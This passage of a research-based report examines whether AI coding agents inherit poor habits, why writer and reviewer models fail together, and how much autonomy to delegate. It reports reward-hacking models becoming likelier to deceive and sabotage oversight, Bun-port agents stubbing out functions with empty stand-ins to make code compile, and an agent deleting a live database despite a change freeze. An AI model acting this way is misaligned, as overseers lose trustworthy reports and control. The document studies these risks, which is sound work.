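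Even the deliberate version of the experiment often fails to produce the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and was not yet misaligned, so the researchers could stop training at that point. These results do not rule out a small effect from poor code in pretraining. To measure one, researchers would have to vary the amount of such code and then test the models on unrelated questions.

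Further training can reverse much of the harm. In the OpenAI experiments, training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment on the researchers' tests. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after further training on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, models passed the standard tests but still occasionally gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training data. Coding agents routinely receive such prompts, so tests made up only of general questions could miss the problem.

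Wang and colleagues have a more relevant result for agents trained on coding rewards. They studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Models that learned to do this on real coding tasks became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned.

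## Can human reviewers or a second model catch what was inherited?

Human reviewers and a second model both catch many flaws, but fewer than their error rates alone would suggest, because they often go wrong on the same tasks as the model that wrote the code. Models are now good at finding vulnerabilities when asked to look, even in code they wrote. People who review AI-written code often don't look for vulnerabilities, or have too much code to read closely.

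### What people notice

In an experiment published by Perry and colleagues in 2023, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than programmers without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Assistants have changed so much since then that the result is weak evidence about the security of code written with them today. The overconfidence still matters for review, because someone who thinks code is secure has little reason to check it.

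In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them work on a programming task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more recent assistant. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

One task was to let users update their profiles. The assistant's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID number. One developer noticed this immediately. Another, working on a different task, asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it identified a risk of overload attacks that the developer had not considered. The other 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Neither seniority nor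 experience with AI tools predicted who would do well.

The interviews had just covered security, which should have made the developers more alert than usual. But one of them said that he would not have accepted the same result at work. The study also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that the assistant made anyone less careful.

### What a revert rate leaves out

A much larger study seems more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with the help of AI. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.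 The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, did not rise.

But a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. The vulnerable order search would probably never be reverted. It gives ordinary customers the right orders, and if one of them reported an error after searching for "child's chair", a programmer would be more likely to patch the function than to remove the feature. Reverts also lag behind the changes they undo, so when output grows quickly, the revert rate compares reverts of last month's smaller output with this month's larger total. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

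They also found that human review had become thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. These reviewers may have read the code carefully, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

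Public projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that by June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had written on all pull requests in early 2024. The figure for other pull requests was 46 per cent, so reviewers had become less thorough with everyone's code. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a November 2026 survey of developers, suggests that automated review has not solved the problem of volume either.

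The evidence on whether AI makes code worse is mixed. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026), which He and colleagues cite, developers had no more difficulty extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. That experiment measured maintainability, so it doesn't contradict Perry and colleagues' result on security.

### Why two checks can miss the same flaw

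Multiplying an agent's error rate by a reviewer's miss rate gives the share of tasks that end with an uncaught vulnerability only if the two fail independently. For example, if an agent writes a vulnerability in 16 per cent of tasks and a reviewer independently misses 18 per cent of vulnerabilities, about 3 per cent of tasks should end with one that nobody caught. The true figure can be much higher if the agent and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases, which is called correlated failure.

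Eckhardt and Lee described the effect mathematically in the 1980s, to explain why separately written programs fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write and check code. For any given task, let b be the chance that the writer introduces a certain type of flaw, and t the chance that the checker misses the flaw if it is there. If the two errors are independent within that task, the flaw escapes with probability b × t. Averaging over all tasks gives

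```
escape rate = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)
```

E means the average over tasks. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same tasks. Multiplying the two error rates leaves out the covariance.

Suppose that 80 per cent of tasks are easy and 20 per cent are hard, with these invented error rates:

| | Share of tasks | b | t | b × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 80% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
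| Hard tasks | 20% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The average of b is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, and the average of t is 0.18. If b and t were independent, the escape rate would be 0.16 × 0.18, or 2.9 per cent. The true rate is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.42, or 8.6 per cent, about three times as high. The difference, 0.057, is the covariance of b and t.

In 1,000 tasks, the writer would introduce 160 flaws and the checker would miss 86 of them, all but two in hard tasks. That is a miss rate of 54 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for flaws planted evenly across the tasks to test the checker. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the writer's own flaws by the miss rate on flaws planted independently. A result of 1 means that the writer and checker fail independently, and here the result is 3.

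The example also shows why a checker's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. The table compares several checkers for the same writer:

| Checker | Average miss rate | Flaws that escape per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The original checker | 18% | 86 |
| Two such checkers, independent within each task | – | 59 |
| Misses 30% of flaws on every task | 30% | 48 |
| Misses 50% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones | 42% | 32 |

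The checker with the lowest average detection rate lets the fewest flaws through, because it is best at catching the kinds of flaws the code-generating model produces most. Adding a second copy of the original checker helps much less than adding a weaker checker with different strengths.

Some tasks are hard for everyone, which makes the covariance positive even if the writer and checker learned from different code. Shared training data could increase it. If the corpus contains many queries with input pasted into them, one model may write such a query and the other may accept it in review. Ghanem hypothesizes that models writing, defending and testing the same software would share blind spots for this reason, but says nobody has measured this across all three roles.

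The formula may also underestimate how many flaws escape when a system reviews its own work, because it assumes that errors in writing and errors in reviewing are independent once the task is fixed. An agent that misreads a request while writing the code may misread it in the same way while reviewing it.

Human reviewers learned differently from models, so they should fail on somewhat different cases. They can lose this advantage if they read the AI's verdict before looking at the code, because they may adopt its assumptions. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI's answer if they had to form their own judgement first.

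### How often failures coincide

Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification, and ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. The students had not worked together, but many of their shared mistakes involved the same difficult pieces of geometry.

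*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the original entry test of 200 cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. A program with this mistake would report that the points don't fit in a circle of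 radius 3. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

Having three programs vote on each answer still helped, cutting the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. More than half of the original failures came from a single bad program, which the other two programs in a trio could easily outvote. Voting did little against mistakes that the programs shared, and some trios still failed on 419 inputs.

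*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also found overlapping failures, on a wider range of tasks, using 12 models and 224 contest problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 24 per cent of that possible gain. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value allowed, than on ordinary ones.

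It is unclear whether better models share more mistakes, but in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They measured agreement beyond chance, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would, by chance alone, both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy.

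These results come from general questions, not programs, and models' mistakes in code may follow a different pattern. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, although most of those models are well behind the current frontier. Both studies compare models that attempt the same task, whereas a reviewer sees a finished answer and has to find what is wrong with it.

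### What a model catches on review

The strongest evidence against a general blind spot is that models recognise most of their own vulnerabilities. In *Broken by Default*, models caught 78.7 per cent of the 89 vulnerable programs they reviewed, with results ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Those programs came from an earlier, smaller set than the project's main sample of 3,500, which seven models wrote for tasks where security matters. The company that ran the study used its own analyser, which found a vulnerability in 55.8 per cent of the main sample.

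These figures are far higher than they would be if models could not recognise the flaws they had learned to write. They come from older models, and current ones may do better. But the researchers did not test how well the same models find vulnerabilities in other people's code, so it is unclear whether the 21.3 per cent miss rate is higher than usual.

A different model is not automatically a better reviewer. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 competitive programming problems. The reviewer read the draft, could not run it, and submitted a final program. The table shows the share of final programs that passed every test:

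| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by nearly 13 percentage points, which is further evidence that a model can catch its own mistakes. But when it reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three failing programs and broke 13 working ones. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model. Claude could also have solved problems from scratch instead of finding the faults in GPT-5.5's drafts, which would explain why the score after its review was so close to the score for its own drafts.

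Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested more directly which mistakes reviewers find, using 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7 per cent. That was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may reflect GPT-5.4's ability more than the mix of models. Song's records for the same-model reviews are also incomplete. Because the errors were planted, the experiment cannot show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own errors.

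Some faults are invisible to any reviewer who sees only the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself. In the order search, neither a second model nor a human reviewer could tell from the code whether the shop's owner wanted support staff to see every customer's orders.

### From finding flaws to repairing them

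Automated systems can also find vulnerabilities in large existing programs. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems worked without human help. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 per cent) and 18 previously unknown ones in real open-source code, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That is a strong result for machines searching other people's code, but it combines the findings of all the finalists, and any one system would have found fewer.

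Models have improved since then. In *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the security company Tenable describes searching its own software with one of Anthropic's most capable models. Telling a coding agent to look for bugs had not worked well, because the agent used up its working memory on understanding the program. Tenable built a system that divided the work into many narrow searches by separate agents and had the model attack a running copy of the software. A finding went to a human analyst only if the model had produced a working attack. The searches turned up many more problems than Tenable's usual tools, and the model could combine several minor weaknesses into one serious attack.

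Requiring a working attack removes most false alarms, but it doesn't reveal the vulnerabilities that a model misses. Tenable found that each repeated search turned up about half as many new problems as the one before, and estimated that three searches would find seven eighths of all flaws. That estimate assumes the model would eventually find every flaw, but there may be some it always overlooks. Tenable acknowledges that it doesn't know whether it has found most of the real bugs. It also says that a senior expert still has to describe how attackers might approach the system, and that without a good description the model produces plausible but wrong findings.

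Repair seems to lag behind detection. The systems in DARPA's contest repaired 11 of the 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities they found. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 353 projects built with AI, each containing three to seven vulnerabilities. To succeed, an agent had to find and repair every vulnerability in a project without breaking its functions. The best agent, using GLM-5.3, succeeded in 28.3 per cent of attempts, and one using GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 26.1 per cent.

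This strict scoring makes the agents look worse at individual repairs than they probably are. An agent with an independent 70 per cent chance of dealing correctly with each vulnerability would fully repair only 34 per cent of projects with three vulnerabilities and 24 per cent of those with four. SecProbe also doesn't distinguish vulnerabilities that an agent never noticed from those it tried and failed to repair. Experts also found that 8 of 100 repairs that passed the tests had not fully fixed the problem. A team that uses a model to find flaws therefore still needs to check the repairs.

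### Checks that fail differently

Analysers, tests and proofs do not judge code by how familiar it looks. An analyser with a rule against pasted queries flags one whether it appears once or a million times in public code. Each of these methods has gaps of its own:

| Check | What it compares the code with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Patterns described in its rules | Flaws that match no rule |
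| Test | The expected result for chosen inputs | Inputs that nobody chose |
| Fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs | Crashes and other visible failures | Data that leaks without a crash |
| Formal proof | A written specification | Errors in the specification or in assumptions about the hardware |

In the coincident-failure model, an analyser's t, the probability that it misses a flaw, is close to zero for flaws that its rules cover and close to one for the rest. Even an analyser with a high average t can be valuable for checking a code-generating model's output, provided that its rules cover the flaws the model tends to write.

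They sometimes don't. *Broken by Default* compared six widely used analysers on 90 vulnerabilities that a formal solver had proved, and together the analysers missed 88. Many of these cases involved a line of C like this one, which reserves memory for n whole numbers:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes. If n is 1,073,741,825, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the largest value 32-bit arithmetic can hold is 4,294,967,295. The result wraps round to 4, so the program reserves space for one number and then writes past the end of it. The solver finds such a value of n by treating the multiplication as an equation. The line is ordinary C, and the analysers mostly look for suspicious patterns or follow data through the program.

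The comparison favours the company's own product, because that product selected the 90 cases. The proof also shows only that some value of n causes the problem. The line may be harmless if another part of the program limits n or the calculation uses 64-bit arithmetic. Still, six tools can all fail in the same way, even if they fail differently from a model.

An analyser can also become less useful as a check if developers have already used it to train the model. Suppose a model writes 100 vulnerabilities and an analyser detects 80. If training with that analyser removes 76 of those 80, 24 vulnerabilities remain, of which the analyser detects only four. The code is much safer, but the analyser's detection rate has fallen from 80 to 17 per cent. A clean report from the same tool would then be weak evidence that no vulnerabilities remain, and a different kind of check would be more informative.

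What a test catches depends on who writes it. As Ghanem points out, an agent that misunderstood a request can write tests that confirm its misunderstanding. For the order search, a useful test would log in as Alice and try to fetch Bob's orders. This would catch a missing access restriction regardless of which model wrote the code.

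## How much judgement should be delegated to coding agents?

Coding agents can reasonably make choices that are easy to undo and that an independent check can verify, such as the name of a variable. People should keep choices that are hard to reverse or that depend on unwritten rules, such as who may see a customer's payments. The poor habits that models inherit from training data are one reason for such limits, but limits also have drawbacks, and the most detailed proposals include no evidence that the limits improve code.

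### Five arguments for restriction

People who want to restrict coding agents rely on five main arguments:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Common choices | A model's default is whatever was common in its training. The right design depends on the project. | People should choose the design. |
| Missing history | Judgement comes from knowing which designs people rejected and which failed later. Public code mostly shows the designs they kept. | Agents should not settle questions that need this judgement. |
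| Late faults | Bad structure passes tests and causes trouble months later. Agents add code faster than people can notice the damage. | People should control the structure and limit how much agents write. |
| Repeated habits | Many projects use the same few models. A model tends to make the same mistake wherever the same choice comes up. | Agents should not make a choice alone if a shared mistake would be serious. |
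| Accountability | Somebody must answer for a serious decision. Nobody can question, punish or sue a model. | People must make serious decisions. |

### Common choices and missing history

Zechner (2026) argues in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* that people who ask agents to design an application get needless complexity because agents "have seen many bad architectural decisions in their training data". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) thinks this criticism has considerable credibility because Zechner created Pi, a framework for building agents.

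However, a model's defaults can differ greatly from what was common in its training code. Instruction training made some open models write far fewer vulnerabilities, and a current agent can study a project before choosing, as Claude Fable 5.1 did before it protected Home Assistant's error log. Common choices are also often good ones, such as using placeholders in database queries. The argument is therefore strongest when the agent lacks facts about the project, and a person can often supply those facts without making every decision.

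Zechner also raises a problem that better training would not solve. An agent has to search a project for the relevant code, and the bigger the project, the more it misses. It then duplicates existing functions or makes changes that suit one file but conflict with the rest. Human programmers on large projects have this problem too, but someone who designed the system knows roughly where everything is and can direct the agent to it.

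The argument from missing history is that code alone does not show the reasons behind a design. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) cites the researcher Ipek Ozkaya's point that architecture decisions record why a system has its structure. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples keeps past years' orders in a separate database. The code shows two databases, but not that the team once had only one, or that searches of old orders slowed the checkout every December. An agent asked to simplify the system might merge the two databases.

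De La Cruz analysed published research and public statements by prominent figures, but did not measure how well agents design software. Models also learn from more than finished code. Programmers discuss rejected designs in pull requests and bug reports, and some model developers, including the makers of MiniMax-M2, collect pull requests for training. A team can write the reasons for its design choices in a file that the agent reads before it starts.

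Training is less good at teaching models about failures that develop slowly. A model usually receives its reward when the tests finish, but the December slowdown might take a year to appear. A senior engineer who has seen how similar systems change over the years probably still has an advantage on such questions, though a junior one may not.

### Late faults and repeated habits

Zechner also argues that small faults in agent-written code pile up before anyone feels their effect. A duplicated function does little harm by itself, and a programmer who keeps running into bad code will eventually fix it. People also write slowly, which limits how many faults they can add in a day, whereas agents can write 20,000 lines in a few hours.

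Suppose a team's agents write 5,000 lines a day and its members can read 1,500 closely. After 20 working days, the project contains 70,000 lines that nobody has read closely. Zechner proposes limiting the code agents write each day to what people can review, and writing the architecture and the interfaces between components by hand.

Some evidence supports the worry. Code complexity rose and stayed high in the open-source projects that adopted Cursor. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65 per cent of the 203 developers surveyed, all of whom use coding agents, said they had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

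But agents may also make bad structure easier to replace. If a team can rebuild a program in two weeks rather than a year, discovering a poor design late does less harm. The programmer Jarred Sumner, who says that choosing a large project's programming language was until very recently a one-way decision, reversed one such choice in 11 days with the help of agents. The argument holds only if the team has tests it can trust, and Zechner warns that tests written by the same agents may be no more reliable than the code.

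In 2003, security researchers argued that if everyone runs the same operating system, one flaw exposes everyone. Ghanem applies this argument to the habits that coding models repeat, citing an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 per cent of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

Repeating the same choice across many programs doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes a very bad outcome more likely. Suppose 1,000 shops each need a login page, and each page has a 5 per cent chance of a certain flaw. If 1,000 programmers work independently, about 50 shops will have the flaw, with a standard deviation of about 7. If one model writes all the pages and always makes the same choice, there is a 95 per cent chance that no shop has the flaw and a 5 per cent chance that all of them do. The average is still 50,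 but the standard deviation is about 218. An attacker who found the flaw in one shop could also use it against the others.

Programmers are not fully independent of one another, since many copy from the same tutorials, and models are not fully consistent. A habit shared through one model is also easier to correct, because the model's developer can change a default for every future project with one round of training, while nobody can retrain every programmer. Code that the old model already wrote would still need repair.

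### Who answers for the result

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives four reasons why delegating to software differs from delegating to a colleague:

- A colleague who approves a change bears professional and legal responsibility for it, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for that.
- Organisations designed their meetings, audits and sign-offs for the speed at which people work.
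- Outsiders can steer an agent by planting instructions in the documents it reads.
- People usually show when they are unsure, but models sound about equally confident whether or not they are right.

Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The platform company's chief executive publicly took responsibility. The company then separated development data from live data and made it easier to restore earlier versions.

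But a person can answer for a decision without making it, as the head of a hospital answers for operations that surgeons perform. Ghanem accepts this and reserves three functions for people: deciding what the system should do, answering for the results, and being able to stop it. None of these requires a person to approve every action.

Accountability requires the responsible person to know what is going on. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues admitted that they sometimes accept an agent's code without fully grasping it, to save the time that a rewrite would need. Nearly as many, 46 per cent, worried about having to answer for code that they only partly understood or that no longer felt like their own.

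The person who requested the code is not always the right one to hold responsible. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun et al., 2024) argues that AI developers and organisations that produce code at scale should share the burden of making it secure. The company that trained a model can measure and change defaults that a beginner cannot judge.

### The case for wider delegation

Restricting agents makes sense only if human programmers would do better. Humans wrote the vulnerable code in the training data, and the benchmarks do not show that programmers now make fewer mistakes than agents.

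Human approval can also be a formality. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or open a sensitive file. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Twenty-one per cent did so for reading passwords and sensitive files, and 36 per cent for access to the internet and outside services.

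Developers who reviewed code carefully did little better, at 61 per cent compared with 67 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none.

These are self-reports, and quickly approving a familiar, harmless command can be sensible. But they show that requiring a person to approve each action does not ensure that the person thinks about it. Ghanem cites research in which both experts and novices stopped checking systems that were usually right. Ghanem predicts that when an agent takes many actions, carefully checking a sample afterwards would catch more errors than approving each one in advance. None of the work Ghanem cites tested this prediction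 for coding agents, and it supports moving oversight to after the agent acts more than it supports removing oversight.

Strict limits also reduce output. In the invented team above, capping output at what people can read would cut it from 5,000 lines a day to 1,500. Some of the lost lines would have been bloat, but others would have been useful features or security fixes. Holding a security fix for approval can be dangerous if attackers already know about the vulnerability.

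### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices, and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Human rewrites also tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into two years or more, because developers keep adding features to the old version that the new one then needs.

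Sumner supervised the work closely and divided it into stages:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude agreeing on how to translate common Zig patterns. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and he read the resulting guides.
2. The agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. For each remaining file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning.
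4. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on every platform. They did not skip or delete any tests.

Up to 64 agents worked at once, and Sumner had to catch their mistakes. Early on, the agents interfered with each other's work by running commands that reset shared files. When he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He usually changed their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

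The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, the agents left a temporary value of 64 where the original effectively used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake in the Zig code that the agents had copied. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of a list.

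The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program.

The port shows that supervised agents can do a huge amount of work, but Sumner delegated little judgement about design to them. He chose to keep the existing architecture, and the old program specified what the new one should do. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and it was written in a third language, so it worked on both versions. A team building a new application has none of these advantages. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude, and he might not have published a blog post about the port if it had failed.

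### Matching the limit to the decision

Ghanem's proposal sets a separate limit for each kind of action, using five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supplies information at most | Do the work |
| 1 | Proposes | Decide and act |
| 2 | Prepares an action and carries it out after approval | Approve each action |
| 3 | Acts alone within limits set in advance | Set the limits, watch, and check a sample afterwards |
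| 4 | Acts alone | Hear about it afterwards, if at all |

Five criteria determine the highest level that is acceptable:

- **Consequence:** how much harm a mistake would do.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- **Time-criticality:** how soon someone must decide, compared with how long a competent person needs for a review.
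- **Verifiability:** whether a check that is independent of the agent can show that the result is right.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the information the agent acts on, or the action affects the agent's own training or checks.

Level 4 is acceptable only if an action is easy to undo, does little harm if it goes wrong, can be checked independently and is out of attackers' reach. Serious or irreversible actions belong at level 2 if there is time for a proper review. If no independent check exists and the action is serious or exposed to attackers, the agent should only advise. People should always make some decisions themselves, such as whether to change the specification or accept a known risk.

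Here is how the criteria apply to three ordinary tasks:

| | Renaming a variable | Adding a login page | Changing a payment database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low | High: strangers could get into accounts | High: customers could lose money |
| Reversibility | High | Partial: the team can restore the code but not recall stolen data | Low, unless the team has a tested backup |
| Time-criticality | Low | Low | Usually low |
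| Verifiability | High: the compiler and tests catch most mistakes | Depends on whether tests cover the security rules | Partial: a trial run on a copy can compare totals |
| Adversarial exposure | Low | High: anyone can type into the page | Depends on which data outsiders can enter |
| Highest level | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Ghanem puts login code at level 2, but the right level also depends on how well the team has prepared. If nobody has decided how many wrong passwords to allow, no test can check the limit, and the agent should perhaps only advise. Once the shop's owner sets the limit at ten and somebody writes a test that tries an eleventh password, an agent can write the login page and a person can approve it.

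A team can also divide a task between an agent and a person. The agent could write the change to the payment database and test it on a copy with little supervision, and a person could approve the run on live data. The owner should decide whether to delete old payment records. Even renaming something can need approval if programs at other companies rely on the old name.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete to an agent that starts maintenance work by itself. The levels describe how people use an agent, so the same product can be at different levels in different sessions. Security changes most at two points. When an agent starts to run commands, a mistake can affect the programmer's own machine. When people approve only the finished result, a mistake can reach shared systems before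 anyone checks it.

### Writing the limits down

Teams already decide what their agents may do, but *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) argues that teams bury these decisions in prompts and tool settings. The paper proposes a written Agentic Delegation Policy that sorts actions into three tiers: those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. The policy also states when the agent must stop, what it may remember, when it must ask a person, and what the team must retest after a model upgrade.

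In one example, a code-review agent may read changes and run a static analyser without approval. It may draft comments for a developer to approve, but it may never merge a pull request or change the build settings. Similarly, the shop could let an agent write the order search query and run the tests, have it propose rules for which staff can see which orders, and forbid it to touch live customer data.

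Before writing a policy, a team has to justify using an agent at all. The team compares the agent with simpler options on six criteria and states in advance how much better the agent must perform. The code-review agent fails four of the six criteria, so Arora and colleagues would use an ordinary prompted model for code review.

Dykstra includes "bounded delegation" among five design principles, and also proposes that systems keep a register of what remains unknown. The register could help with decisions the agent makes silently, which a delegation policy may not cover. Someone who forgets to mention login attempts in a request may well forget them in the policy too. Requiring the agent to list its security decisions would reveal some of these gaps, but only those the agent recognised.

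### What developers and employers do now

Developers give agents somewhat more freedom on less risky work. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 53 per cent granted high autonomy for testing and 51 per cent for documentation, compared with 39 per cent for security and compliance and 34 per cent for planning. But autonomy depended much more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2 per cent.

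The researchers also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy, and analysed 175 answers. Two thirds asked for more reliable agents. Another common request, in 59 per cent of answers, was for agents with at least one of these properties:

| Property | What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | To see what the agent does and why | 35% |
| Bounded | Limits on what it can access or change | 34% |
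| Reversible | A way to undo its mistakes or contain the damage | 19% |

Developers mentioned reversibility least often, although Ghanem ranks it first. As safeguards, about 63 per cent of developers required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53 per cent restricted the agent's access, but only 20 per cent logged or audited what it did. The sample was not meant to be representative, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

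For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Several safety-critical organisations allowed AI only to complete code inside components that people had defined. At a company making driver-assistance software, AI had little role in the architecture of the whole system, a larger role in building components, and a growing role in reorganising small modules. Two practitioners in enterprise software said most clearly that people should keep control of architecture, though their organisations used AI widely for coding.

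A bank in the same study required a person to be involved in every use of AI. At a national government's digital service, about 94 per cent of development staff used AI every day before the organisation had formal policies for it. The team made its own rule never to give the model real personal data. The researchers chose the interviewees for variety, so the study does not show how common these rules are.

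Other rules concern which code may reach users. Willison quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying in September 2026 that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human code. Cherny listed automated tests, security reviews and daily fuzzing among Anthropic's safeguards. Ji and colleagues recommended in 2024 that organisations check all code for security before it enters production, whoever wrote it. A single standard is easier to enforce when nobody can tell which lines a model wrote, but a higher standard for AI-written code makes sense if people read it less closely.

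In the open-source project Bun, fuzzers send the bugs they find to Claude, which proposes fixes, and people review each fix.

Some laws also require human control. Ghanem points to the European Union's AI Act, under which developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee and stop them. The requirement depends on what a system is used for, so it does not specify which coding decisions an ordinary software company should leave to an agent.

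### Whether limits improve the code

Neither Ghanem nor Arora and colleagues report comparing code written with and without their limits. Ghanem's paper contains no new experiment, and Arora and colleagues describe testing on real systems as their next step. Bosch and colleagues hypothesise, and leave for others to test, that giving AI more authority than an organisation can check causes trouble, while giving it too little creates needless friction. The developer survey covers what people do and want, but did not measure the quality of their code.

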